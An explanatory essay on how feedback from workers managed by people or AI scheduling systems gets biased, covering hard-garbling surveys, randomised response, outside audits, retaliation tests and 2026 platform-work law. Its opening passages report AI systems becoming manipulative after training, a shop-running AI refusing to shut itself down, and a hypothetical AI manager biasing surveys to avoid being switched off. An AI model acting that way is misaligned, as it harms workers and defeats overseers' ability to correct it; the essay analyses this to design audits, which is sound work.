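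Another objection, which has some merit, is that a well-trained system would refuse to manipulate anyone. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo turned journalists down when they tried to get it to buy firearms and forged a letter on hotel stationery to make a request look official. The chatbots in the 2024 experiment became manipulative because repeated training weakened their good behaviour, which won't happen to a system that nobody retrains. A modern system might well refuse to threaten workers or falsify their answers, even if its owner had set it a target.

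But many ways of biasing feedback don't look wrong when a system does them. Removing inactive accounts from a mailing list is good housekeeping, and asking how someone is after a good shift is friendly. A system that would never lie could do both. It would also have many chances to make mistakes. If it sent each of the 1,000 workers one message on each of 250 working days, and only one message in 1,000 put improper pressure on someone, it would still send 250 such messages a year.

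AI systems may also behave worse as developers pursue better results. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", according to The Star. He has also said that Luna was no more ruthless than a human boss, and that a human boss would have acted sooner. His lab benefits from attention to both claims, and neither is evidence of how a system would behave if workers' answers could get it switched off.

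One incident is only weak evidence on that point. A member of Fortune's staff asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. Petersson joked about a self-preservation instinct. But the staff member was one of many people trying to break the system, and a shop assistant that shut down whenever a visitor asked would be useless. In a proper test, the system's real operator would tell the system that it will be replaced if staff feedback is poor, then check whether it treats the survey differently.

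Such a test is much easier with software than with people. After the dismissal, Andon Labs replayed the same situation with seven advanced models, and The Star reports that the most capable ones would have reached the same verdict while weaker ones hesitated more. An auditor could likewise replay a month of an AI manager's decisions, once with the survey on its calendar and once with every mention of it removed. If the version with the survey on its calendar gives out more bonuses or sends warmer messages in the week before it, the survey is the cause, whatever reasons the system gives. The comparison wouldn't reveal habits learned in training, such as hiding bad news from workers, because they would appear in both versions. To find those, the auditor would have to compare what the system told workers with what happened to their pay and shifts.

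## Surveys that hide who complained

In the hypothetical company, 63 of the 126 dissatisfied respondents ticked "satisfied" because they feared losing shifts. The company could promise them confidentiality, but they couldn't check that it kept its promise. It could instead make each record unreliable by having the survey software randomly turn some "no" answers into complaints. A worker whose recorded complaint leaked would then have what economists call plausible deniability, because she could credibly say that the software may have created it.

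### A worker's decision to report

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, model the choice facing a worker whose manager has mistreated her. A survey asks whether he has, and she can answer yes or no. Let

- b = the personal benefit of speaking up
- s = the social benefit of a recorded complaint, which might lead to an investigation or a better policy
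- p = the chance, as she sees it, that her recorded answer leaks
- K = what a leak would cost her in retaliation and lost reputation, which rises with other people's belief that she complained

Even if nobody breaches confidence, the manager may infer a complaint from the company's response, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. A well-run company therefore can't prevent every leak.

Under direct elicitation, which means asking outright and recording the answer as given, a leaked complaint leaves no doubt about who made it. The worker complains if

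b + s ≥ p × K(100%)

Suppose the warehouse picker values speaking up at $10 and the chance of a remedy at $20. She thinks there is a 2% chance of a leak, and that being known as a complainer would cost her $2,000 in lost shifts. The expected cost of $40 exceeds the $30 benefit, so she answers no.

Hard garbling is a survey design that automatically records a known random share of "no" answers as "yes". It never changes a "yes". If the share is π, the worker complains when

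b + (1 − π) × (s − p × K(belief)) ≥ 0

The belief is now below 100% because the software may have produced the complaint. The factor (1 − π) appears because the software may record a cautious "no" as a complaint anyway, which makes that answer less useful to her.

If the garbling rate is 0.2 and 10% of workers intend to complain, someone who sees her recorded complaint should think there is a 36% chance that she meant it. If the cost of a leak is proportional to this belief, the expected cost falls from $40 to about $14. The left-hand side of the condition is then about $15, so she complains.

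### Recovering the number of real complaints

The 36% comes from counting the two kinds of recorded complaint. Among 1,000 workers, 100 intend to complain and the software records all of them. It also turns 20% of the other 900 answers into complaints, which adds 180. The recorded share is

0.10 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%

and only 100 of the 280 recorded complaints, or 36%, are real. The board can't tell which ones, but it knows the garbling rate, so it can estimate how many there are:

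intended share = (recorded share − π) ÷ (1 − π) = (0.28 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 10%

The protection weakens as complaints become more common. If half of the workers intended to complain, 500 of the 600 recorded complaints (83%) would be real, and the picker would narrowly decide to keep quiet. A rate that works for rare problems such as harassment may therefore be too low for a grievance that half the warehouse shares, although a manager would also find it harder to punish that many workers.

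If garbling led all 126 dissatisfied respondents to answer honestly, the hypothetical company's estimate of satisfaction would fall to about 78.0%. That matches the estimate from a second survey that the system couldn't see, but it is still well above the true 60%.

### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that had over 25,000 workers. Its senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff. The experiment ran from September to November 2021, according to its registry entry, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*. Interviewers from a Bangladeshi university institute phoned workers outside working hours and surveyed 2,245 people from two plants, 63% of those they tried to contact. Most of the others never answered.

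The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct elicitation or to hard garbling at a rate of 20%. The questions covered threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by the worker's line supervisor in the past year. For each type, the interviewer read out a list of actions and asked for a single yes or no, so nobody had to say which action they had experienced.

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase from hard garbling |
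|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

The increases in reported physical and sexual harassment look so large partly because the starting figures are small. The comparison group had about 400 people, so 1.5% is only about six of them. When Boudreau and colleagues pooled everyone they had asked directly, 1.9% reported physical harassment and 2.8% sexual harassment, compared with 5.7% and 7.7% under garbling. The effect is still large on those figures, but garbling roughly tripled reports instead of nearly quadrupling them.

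The increases in percentage points are also uncertain. The 2023 paper calculates standard errors differently from its registered plan, reasonably, because the garbling wasn't independent from one worker to the next. Slides by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), also titled *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, use the planned method. With that method, all three effects remain statistically significant, but the plausible range for physical harassment runs from about 1 to 8 points. A conference abstract for the paper (Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, 2025) reports the same headline percentages.

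The researchers also tried two simpler ways to reassure workers. With some, interviewers built rapport by chatting about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions. With others, they skipped questions that identified the worker's team and supervisor. Neither method had a statistically significant effect overall. Rapport may have encouraged women to report sexual harassment and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), an article by the researchers, suggests that building trust may matter more where workers get weaker promises of confidentiality. Everyone in the experiment had received strong promises, and many apparently still didn't report harassment when asked directly.

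If a survey doesn't record each worker's team, the company also can't tell how widely the problem is spread. With teams recorded, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that at least one worker reported threats in 72% of teams, sexual harassment in 40% and physical harassment in 25%. Firing a few bad supervisors would therefore not have solved the problem.

Only 8% of teams with one worker reporting sexual harassment had a second. The researchers conclude that a rule requiring two complainants would miss most cases. The 8% figure may overstate how isolated victims are. It covers about seven respondents per team, and the average team had 53 members, so a second victim could easily have been among the other 46.

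### Did deniability cause the increase?

Workers in the garbling group might have found the explanation itself reassuring. It included the sentence "Our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue", which the direct group didn't hear. If that sentence caused the result, a company could get the same result by saying it without garbling any answers, at least until workers found out.

Boudreau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this. Over 90% of the garbling group answered both comprehension questions correctly, and the effects remained significant when the researchers counted everyone else in that group as answering no. But the correct answer to both questions was "true", so a worker who agreed with whatever the interviewer said would also have passed.

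The other evidence comes from the next question, in which interviewers asked everyone directly whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. If the explanation had made people more trusting in general, the garbling group should have said yes more often, but it didn't. This is better evidence, though workers may be less afraid to complain about leave than about harassment, so extra trust would have changed their answers little. The researchers accept that the matter isn't settled.

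In their next trial, described in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (2025), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues plan to survey 5,377 workers at three to five factories that supply an international clothing company. They will compare asking workers directly with garbling at rates of 1% and 20%, and will give all groups assurances that are as similar as possible.

A 1% garbling rate gives workers very little statistical protection. If 10% of workers intend to complain, 92% of the recorded complaints will be real. If workers still report as much harassment at 1% as at 20%, they may be responding to the reassurance, or they may not understand the probabilities. The researchers also suggest that workers may value any deniability, however small, because whoever sees a leaked record may not know the garbling rate. That would help companies, since a lower rate makes each complaint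 more informative.

The trial also includes a question about fatal accidents at the factory. The researchers can compare the answers with newspaper reports to see whether garbling leads people to report things that never happened. The plan says that a community survey and a pilot have already replicated the main effect, but gives no figures for them. Data collection was due to end by 31 March 2026. The registry entry, Boudreau (2026), dates from January and contains no results.

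### When workers have to add the noise themselves

An older method, randomised response, which S. L. Warner proposed in 1965, leaves the randomness to the respondent. A worker might roll a die in private. If it lands on 1 or 2, she says "yes" whatever the truth is. Otherwise she answers honestly. The interviewer never sees the die, so he can't tell whether a "yes" was her honest answer or was required by the roll.

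In a related method, the list question, one random group of workers gets a list of harmless statements and another gets the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "my supervisor has hit me". Workers say only how many statements are true. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of workers for whom the sensitive statement is true.

Both methods depend on workers following the instructions, and a frightened worker has a good reason not to. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers have a complaint. If everyone follows the instructions, about 300 of the other 900 will say "yes" because they rolled a 1 or a 2. But a "yes" could bring suspicion on them, so suppose half of those 300 say "no" instead. The survey then gets 250 "yes" answers, and 40% of them come from workers who really have a complaint, up from 25%. That gives the other workers without a complaint more reason to say "no",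 and as more of them do, fewer random "yes" answers are left to hide the real complaints. The usual formula also fails, because it assumes that everyone complied. Here it puts the share of workers with a complaint at −12.5%.

A manager can speed this up by telling staff never to say "yes", or always to give the lowest plausible number on a list question. Under hard garbling, he could pressure them all to answer "no", but the software would still record a fifth of those answers as complaints, so the next worker with something to report would be as well hidden as before.

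A 2020 study by Chuang and others, cited by Boudreau and colleagues, found that respondents often broke the rules of both methods and tended to give the least sensitive answer. Randomised response has done better in the laboratory. Theory predicts that it will do no better than direct questioning when people fear retaliation, but *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) found that it did much better than predicted, although hard garbling also beat direct questioning. *Eliciting private information with noise* reports another laboratory experiment in which randomised response made people more truthful, even when the truth made them look worse.

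People may need time to learn that disobeying the survey's instructions is safer. When Chassang and Zehnder let participants learn from how others had fared, behaviour moved towards the theoretical prediction, and they conclude that organisations can't rely on randomised response for regular use. Workers who answer the same survey every month and discuss it with each other have plenty of opportunity to learn.

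Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that randomised response may still be the better choice for a one-off survey by strangers. With randomised response, a worker can see her own die, but under hard garbling she has to believe that the software does what the interviewer says.

### Garbling each team separately

The software can decide independently for each worker whether to turn a "no" into a "yes", or it can select a fixed number of workers in advance and record a "yes" for each of them, whatever they answer. Fixing the number gives a more precise estimate of the share of workers who intended to complain. Suppose 10% of 1,000 workers intend to complain and the garbling rate is 20%. Independent draws give the estimate a standard error of 1.5 percentage points from the garbling alone, and selecting exactly 200 workers in advance reduces that to about 0.5 points.

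A company that wants to compare teams needs to fix the number of automatic "yes" answers in each team. The Bangladeshi experiment came close to this by sorting workers by team and sex and choosing two out of every ten in advance to be recorded as a "yes".

But a fixed number also reveals more to a manager. If he knows that the software preselected exactly two of his ten workers, and he sees three recorded complaints, at least one must be real. If the software instead gave each worker an independent 20% chance of being preselected, he would see three or more recorded complaints 32% of the time even if nobody had complained, so he couldn't be sure. Boudreau and colleagues accepted the weaker protection because they considered the risk of a leak very low. They suggest independent draws where retaliation is a serious danger, which seems to include most surveys that a manager can get hold of.

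### How a manager could defeat the garbling

Hard garbling doesn't protect respondents from a person or system that knows which answers the software changed. In Bangladesh, the interviewers heard the real answers, and this was stated in the script. They were supposed to enter answers using preassigned codes, but one didn't, and the researchers discarded that person's 101 interviews. The researchers caught the problem because they were checking the data and wanted the method to work. A scheduling system that ran the survey through its own app could store each worker's original answer before garbling it, and the workers would see the same screen.

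A manager who controls the random draws also has a new way to bias the result. Suppose he tells the board that the garbling rate is 20% but secretly sets it to 10%. If 10% of workers complain, 19% of the recorded answers will be complaints. The board subtracts 20%, gets a slightly negative number and concludes that nobody complained. Someone outside the manager's control therefore has to make the draws and keep them secret.

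Even then, a manager with other data can partly undo the garbling. In the earlier example, a recorded complaint had a 36% chance of being real. If people with a real complaint are four times as likely as others to have contacted support that month, that chance rises to 69% for a recorded complaint from someone who did. Gig platforms log calls, messages and clicks, so an AI manager could have many such clues.

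Repeating the survey also makes real complainers easier to identify, which matters because the method's designers intend it for continuous monitoring. Suppose the same 100 workers complain in three monthly surveys, and the software makes fresh draws each time. Only about seven of the other 900 will have an automatic complaint in all three months, so anyone with three recorded complaints in a row has a 93% chance of being a real complainer. The software could reuse each worker's first draw, but then a record that changed from "yes" to "no" would reveal that the earlier complaint was real. Deleting the names after each survey, or questioning different people each time, would be safer.

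A manager may also not care whether he punishes the right people, which would violate the model's assumption that a leak costs a worker less when others are less sure she complained. If he cuts $2,000 of shifts from everyone with a recorded complaint, the picker's expected cost goes back up to $40, and she answers no even with garbling. But he has to punish 280 people to reach 100 critics, which is expensive and hard to hide, so this is probably rarer than targeted retaliation. Punishing a whole team is easier, because he can cancel everyone's overtime knowing only the team's complaint total.

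Workers with nothing to report bear some of this risk, because the software records a fifth of them as having complained. Boudreau and colleagues surveyed workers two weeks after the Bangladeshi interviews and found no sign that garbling had harmed their mental health or job satisfaction. But nobody had leaked the workers' answers, so the survey can't show how those falsely recorded as complaining would fare after a leak.

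### Acting on complaints that may not be real

The uncertainty that protects workers also protects managers who deserve to be punished. At the rate of sexual harassment that workers reported under garbling, 7.7%, only about 29% of the recorded complaints would be real, so it would be unjust to dismiss a supervisor over a single complaint. VoxDev's article suggests milder responses, such as a training seminar, a more thorough annual review or moving the worker to another team, and says that firing a manager would require further investigation. An investigator would presumably begin by asking the worker what happened, and she would then have to decide again whether to complain, this time without deniability.

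Garbling also makes it difficult to ask for details. In Bangladesh, interviewers could ask workers in the direct group about any harassment they reported, including whether they had used the company's complaint channels. They couldn't ask this in the garbling group without revealing which answers were real. A company can therefore use a garbled survey to find out how common unexplained penalties are, but a worker who wants her $50 back still needs a grievance channel.

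Managers and workers may behave differently once complaints have consequences. According to the 2024 slides, managers could respond to greater anonymity by retaliating more harshly, and workers could start accusing managers who have done nothing wrong. Either would make a change in the number of complaints hard to interpret. Chassang and Zehnder found that false accusations slightly biased their laboratory results. In Bangladesh, Boudreau and colleagues looked for false accusations by men who might want their supervisor's job. They compared workers with at least eight years of schooling, the informal requirement for promotion, with those who had less, and found no consistent difference.

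That result comes from a survey whose only consequence was a figure in a report to senior managers. The manufacturer's longer-term aim, according to the slides, was to collect feedback continuously and tie it to managers' incentives. This would give managers more reason to interfere and ambitious workers more reason to lie. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theory suggests that a company should start with weak enforcement and add noise until workers are willing to complain, then keep the noise at that level while gradually strengthening enforcement. The Bangladeshi experiment carried out only the first step, and its researchers describe the second as a central question for future work.

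### Sealing ratings and complaints

When two people rate each other, a website can use a simpler rule to prevent one kind of retaliation. It keeps both ratings hidden until both people have submitted one or a deadline has passed, so neither can base a rating on the other's. If each saw the other's rating as soon as it arrived, whoever went second could answer a bad rating with a bad rating, and whoever went first might rate generously to avoid this.

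This rule suits a buyer and a seller who will never deal with each other again. It would protect the picker much less, because the system could still cut her shifts after the ratings came out. A company could collect workers' ratings of a supervisor and the supervisor's ratings of them before releasing either, but that would prevent only retaliatory ratings, and only in that round. It also wouldn't stop people from rating kindly, which seems to have inflated clients' ratings of freelancers even when the freelancers couldn't see who had given which rating.

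Complaints can also be held in what legal scholars call an information escrow, where a third party keeps a complaint unread until someone else complains about the same manager, so that nobody has to come forward alone. Boudreau and colleagues doubt this would help much in the factories they studied, because so few victims had a teammate who also reported harassment. It might work better for complaints about a scheduling system, because the hypothetical system manages all 1,000 workers, while a supervisor in Bangladesh oversees one team. A second complaint would probably arrive within days. The escrow would still have to reveal the complainants' names at some point if they wanted their money back, and punishing two people is not much harder than punishing one.

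## Collecting worker evidence outside the manager's control

Hard garbling works only if someone other than the manager makes the random draws, and it does nothing about the workers who never got the survey. An outside body could take over more of the feedback channel, at a cost:

| What the manager controls | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on the survey list | An outside body draws names from payroll, including people who left during the year | Leavers are hard to reach |
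| When the question goes out | Interviews take place on random days all year | Sudden changes take months to show up |
| What the survey asks | The outside body publishes the questions in advance and keeps them for several years | The survey misses new problems at first |
| What happens to complaints | Another organisation receives them | Trained staff |
| Who gets the next job | An outsider gets a daily copy of every offer of work | Sensitive data to protect |

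### Drawing the sample and the dates

Suppose a research institute takes over the hypothetical company's survey and starts from the payroll, which lists all 1,000 people who worked there during the year, including the 180 who left. If the institute interviewed a random 250 of them and everyone answered truthfully, the result would usually fall between 55% and 65%. The company's own survey had more than twice as many answers but was 29 points too high.

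In practice, some people won't answer. If 70% of current workers and 40% of leavers do, the institute will find that about 62% of respondents are satisfied. It knows that leavers make up 18% of the payroll, so it can correct this by weighting the two groups by their true sizes. About 66% of current workers and 33% of leavers are satisfied, so the weighted figure is 60% again. But only about 18 leavers would answer, so the institute should invite a larger share of them. The correction also assumes that the leavers who answer resemble those who don't.

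The manager could still hand over an incomplete payroll. The institute could check for this by comparing the wages on it with the total wage bill in the company's accounts.

If the institute also picks a random day for each interview, it will conduct about five a week. A manager who wanted to improve the answers with a small bonus would have to pay it every week, which would amount to a pay rise. But a month's 20 interviews have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the board might not notice a sharp fall in satisfaction until much later.

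Fixing the questions in advance stops the manager from dropping an embarrassing one, but he also learns what to improve. If the survey covers rotas but not penalties, he may fix the rotas and leave the penalties alone. The institute could instead publish 50 questions and ask each worker ten of them at random. About 50 of the 250 workers would still be asked each question.

### Outside interviewers and coached workers

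Workers may not trust an outsider either. In the Bangladeshi experiment, many workers apparently hid harassment even from university interviewers who had promised them confidentiality.

A manager who knows when an inspector will visit a factory or warehouse can tell workers what to say and choose who is on shift. Suppose 30% of workers have a serious complaint, but after coaching only 10% of them would tell an inspector. An inspector who interviews 20 workers then has a 54% chance of hearing no complaints. If everyone spoke freely, the chance would be less than 0.1%. Unannounced visits make coaching harder, but if inspections are frequent enough to be worth preparing for, a manager can keep workers coached all the time. Interviews away from the workplace reduce some of this influence, though the manager can still ask workers afterwards what they said.

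### Finding workers without the company's list

Some companies will refuse to share their payroll, and researchers may then be tempted to recruit workers through the platform. *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work* (2026), a study of online freelancers in Kenya, reports that workers who found the study where they found their paid jobs often treated it as another job, which risked making their answers less candid. This method also attracted mainly newcomers and people short of work.

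A general population survey avoids the platforms altogether. *Surveilled and Directed* (Swaner, 2026) used an annual survey of New Yorkers and found that more than one in five did gig work. With gig work that common, a general survey can describe gig workers as a group, but it can't practically be used to judge one employer. In a city of eight million, researchers would have to interview about 8,000 people to find one of the hypothetical company's 1,000 workers.

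Another approach is to ask workers for each other's phone numbers. Researchers usually let participants choose which acquaintances to recruit, and people tend to choose others like themselves. In *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this choice. They asked Bangladeshi garment workers for the number of every garment worker in their recent call log, paid them 10 taka (about $0.12) per number, and picked at random whom to call. In a comparison group, they called the contacts workers felt most comfortable referring.

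The researchers checked their estimates of six characteristics, such as age, marriage and schooling, against a conventional survey from 2017. The 95% confidence intervals contained the 2017 figure for five of the six with random picking, and for four with preferred contacts and the same statistical method. The improvement is small, and the benchmark was about three years old. But the method works without an employer's help, and it reached some people who had left the garment industry.

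Recruitment by referral failed for women, so these results cover only men. About 62% of the men and 45% of the women shared any phone numbers, and the women's referral chains kept ending. Visokay and colleagues suggest that women had fewer contacts at work and less control over their phones, and may have feared repercussions. One woman said, "I know other workers, but I don't want to create problems for them."

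The method is meant for people who are hard to reach for practical reasons, such as a pandemic, rather than people with something to fear. A manager could probably defeat it by announcing that sharing a colleague's number breaks company rules. A gig platform might not need to, since many couriers rarely meet each other.

### Complaints to another organisation

In the hypothetical company, 200 problems led to 40 messages, and the scheduling system logged only 20 of them as complaints. An outside body that received the messages directly would count all 40. It would still miss the other 160 problems unless its channel were easier for workers to find and use.

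Workers might not think it worth the trouble to complain to an outside body. *Analyzing Wage Theft in Day Labor Markets via Principal Agent Models* (2024) reports that American workers often don't report unpaid wages because enforcement is weak and inspections are unlikely. The federal agency responsible had 733 investigators in 2023, a historic low. If an outside body is too small to act, a company doesn't have to interfere with it.

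Handling cases properly also takes skilled people. *FareShare* (2025) describes a drivers' organisation that contests deactivations, where two lead organisers and a lawyer are critical to managing the cases. The researchers built the organisation a tool to estimate how much pay a deactivated driver has lost. Cases like these depend on records of past work, and the company usually holds the most complete ones.

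### A test for cuts after a complaint

The earlier test for retaliation compares critics with similar workers before and after a survey. An auditor could adapt it to formal complaints. The auditor needs records of when each worker complained, when she was available, and every offer the system made her, including its pay, its length and whether she accepted. The company should send copies of these records to the auditor every day, so that nobody can edit them once an investigation starts.

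The auditor should match each complainant with several similar workers who didn't complain, and compare the value of the offers the two groups received per available hour. Repeating the calculation with a false complaint date, say two months before the real one, also helps, because there should be no gap between the groups then.

Offers are a better measure than earnings, because an angry worker may turn down more jobs or work less. Suppose complainants' offers fall from $25 to $22 an hour while the comparison workers' offers fall from $25 to $24. The market explains $1 of the fall, which leaves a possible penalty of $2 an hour. If the false date also produces a gap, the two groups' offers were already diverging and the auditor needs better-matched comparison workers.

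The test can work with few complaints because comparison workers are plentiful. Suppose only 20 people complain in a month, and their weekly earnings vary as much as in the earlier example of a $50 cut. With one comparison worker per complainant and four weeks of records on either side of the complaint, the standard error is about $22 a week, just small enough to detect a $50 cut. With ten comparison workers per complainant, the standard error falls to about $17, and the cut is about three times the standard error.

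A manager who punished only one complainant in five would be harder to catch. The average cut across all complainants would be $10 a week, too small to distinguish from random variation in one month's data. After a year with 240 different complainants, the standard error would be just under $5, and the cut would begin to become detectable.

The manager could also escape detection by cutting everyone's work at a depot where someone complained. The complainant and her colleagues would lose equally and the test would show no difference between them, so the auditor should also compare depots. Or the manager could wait to penalize critics until the test period is over, or offer them jobs with the same pay but worse parking. Keeping the test period secret and checking several features of each job would catch more of this, but probably not all of it.

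Governments can obtain most of the necessary records. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Research*, the five largest companies gave the city data on all covered workers and offers for its first data report on app-based workers, published in April 2026. The city wanted the records, which cover nearly 18 months from January 2024, to study a minimum-pay law. To test for retaliation, it would also need to know who had complained and when.

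### Data that workers request themselves

Workers can sometimes collect the records without a regulator's help. In the United Kingdom, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit, used this right on behalf of Uber drivers. Binns, Stein and colleagues (*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, 2025) analysed the resulting data from 258 drivers, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

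Drivers wanted to know what had happened since 2023, when Uber stopped taking a fixed 25% of each fare and began setting passengers' prices and drivers' pay separately. Uber said its share had remained stable. This is partly supported by drivers' average share, which was still 75% of the fare, but their median share fell to 71% and Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. Of 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour. Binns and colleagues couldn't establish whether the new pricing caused the fall in hourly earnings, because demand and the number of drivers were also changing.

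Data like these avoid several problems with surveys. Drivers didn't have to tell Uber their opinion of it, and those who disliked the company couldn't exaggerate how little it had paid them. The volunteers may have had more trouble with Uber than other drivers had, though they were broadly similar in age and sex to drivers in other sources. Comparing the same people before and after a change reduces the effect of any such difference, but leaves out anyone who quit.

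Uber still decided what the files contained. In February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare apparently began to hold something else, and commission charges disappeared from the payment records. The researchers therefore couldn't calculate Uber's share for the following year. Uber was responding to a court ruling on drivers' employment status at the time, so it may not have made these changes to hide data. The files also had no trip numbers, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by time. Getting companies to hand over data often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

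### Ratings that workers run

Workers can also warn each other about bad employers. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks such as labelling images, an employer could keep a worker's finished work and refuse to pay, and the worker couldn't appeal. Many workers therefore used Turkopticon, a browser add-on maintained by volunteers that displays other workers' ratings of each employer.

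The ratings were anonymous and unverified, but they turned out to be informative. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020), Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov had one research assistant choose tasks from employers with good, bad or no ratings, and another complete the tasks without knowing the ratings. Employers with good and bad ratings promised similar pay per task, but the second assistant's effective wage was 40% higher with the well-rated employers, because their tasks took less time and those employers were less likely to refuse payment.

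Ratings also affected how quickly employers attracted work. The researchers created 36 fictitious employers, 12 with good ratings, 12 with bad ratings and 12 with none, and had them take turns offering the same task. In their preferred analysis, the well-rated employers attracted work 84% faster than the badly rated ones. The effect might have been larger if every worker had used Turkopticon. In a separate survey about how workers chose employers, only 55 of 100 mentioned it.

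The experiment also shows that the ratings were easy to fake. Benson and colleagues wrote eight to 12 reviews for each rated employer, using real reviews of other employers. No one publicly challenged the fakes for more than two and a half days, until a worker noticed the similarities and posted a list of all 24 employers on Reddit. A company that faked reviews for a single name might have escaped notice for much longer. A badly rated employer could also benefit from starting again under a new name, since employers with no ratings attracted work 36% faster than those with bad ones.

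Turkopticon was useful because workers could choose among thousands of employers. The hypothetical warehouse picker has only one, so ratings can help her decide whether to apply for a job there, but they don't let her choose which system assigns her shifts. The ratings could still inform the board if it reads them and allows for the possibility that managers wrote some of them.

### Quits as evidence

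A company already knows how many workers leave, and workers usually lose too much by leaving to do it just to make a point. Outsiders can sometimes measure departures too. *Frailty-Aware Transformer for Recurrent Survival Modeling of Driver Retention in Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2025) studied how long drivers keep working, using data that the City of Toronto had collected.

Quits may not reveal a drop in satisfaction, though, especially in a small company. In the hypothetical company, 10% of satisfied workers and 30% of dissatisfied workers leave each year, for a total of 180. If satisfaction fell from 60% to 50%, the expected total would rise only to 200. The difference between two years has a standard deviation of about 17 from chance alone, so the board could easily miss the change. In a company 20 times as large, quits would rise by 400, with a standard deviation of about 76, and the change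 would be obvious.

Even then, the cause might be a better job market. Comparing the company with similar employers nearby would help to check this. A manager can also lower the number of quits without improving the job, by hiring people with few alternatives, promising a bonus to anyone who stays until January, or recording resignations as dismissals. The board should therefore count everyone who stops working, whatever the recorded reason. For gig workers, who rarely resign, it could count those who have completed no jobs for 60 days.

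### The law in December 2026

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers work that people get through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It bans dismissal by algorithm and limits the monitoring of workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). Platforms must explain how their automated systems evaluate people, and must consult workers' representatives before introducing these systems or substantially changing them. Workers can contest decisions and have a person review significant ones, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports.

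The directive also protects workers from adverse treatment and forbids platforms from processing their private conversations, according to *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating automated systems and let workers contact each other privately. Private contact could help workers discover that several of them lost shifts after complaining.

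A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver count reported in 444's Hungarian article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft.

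The European Commission can take countries to court for putting the directive into national law late. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delays with another directive, on protecting whistleblowers. But a country can meet the deadline with a poor law. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, warned of a serious risk that the Czech Republic would use the directive to weaken protections in other industries, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Poland's draft, by contrast, exceeds the directive's minimum and would require detailed reports from platforms, a lawyer says in Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

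The International Labour Organization adopted the first global treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) notes that the right to organise applies whether or not a worker counts as an employee. Platforms must also disclose automated decision-making and provide human review, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026).

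The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it needs two ratifications to come into force (Benin Web TV's *Digital economy* (2026)). The American government voted against it and is unlikely to ratify it. Even where the convention applies, the ILO cannot enforce it directly, though member states can file complaints that lead to investigations (The Nation (Thailand)'s *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders*).

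American gig workers depend more on local rules, such as Seattle's law on deactivation rights. Workers are unlikely to use a right they haven't heard of, so the city is paying two organisations $534,000 over two years to explain this law and its minimum-pay law to them. The money comes from a licence fee on the app companies, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle Invests in Gig Workers to Ensure They Know Their Rights* (2026).

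These rules mostly concern decisions about individual workers, so a platform can still choose whom to survey, when to survey them and which results to publish. The human who reviews a decision may work for the company that made it. A ban on adverse treatment makes it illegal to give a worker less work because she criticized the platform, but she would have difficulty finding out that this had happened without records like Seattle's. The directive and the convention apply to platforms, so a warehouse that uses scheduling software for its own staff would probably fall outside both.

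### Employers' objections

Employers can reasonably object to the cost. Employment lawyers quoted in Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* expect the directive's stricter requirements for automated systems to be challenging in some countries, and an independent survey would add to the burden. If an interview costs $40, the research institute's 250 interviews would cost $10,000, or $10 a year for each of the 1,000 workers. That seems affordable, but a company with 20 workers would spread the cost of designing the survey and protecting the data over far fewer people.

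A shared fund could run one survey for many small companies. A compulsory fee like Seattle's also makes the company pay without letting it choose who investigates it. An auditor whom the manager hires and can replace has a reason to find nothing wrong. A union has a reason to find problems if bad results help it recruit members, so it would be better for a regulator to appoint the auditor and publish the method.

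Confidentiality is a more difficult problem. Records of every job could reveal where customers live, when a driver goes home and how a company sets its prices. The auditor doesn't need most of this. In the British study, software on a laptop in the nonprofit's office removed names and email addresses from the drivers' data and replaced each driver's ID with a code before the researchers received the files. Detailed location records can still identify people without their names, so an auditor should receive broad areas instead of addresses wherever the test allows. Some risk of a leak will remain, and workers deserve a say in whether to accept it.

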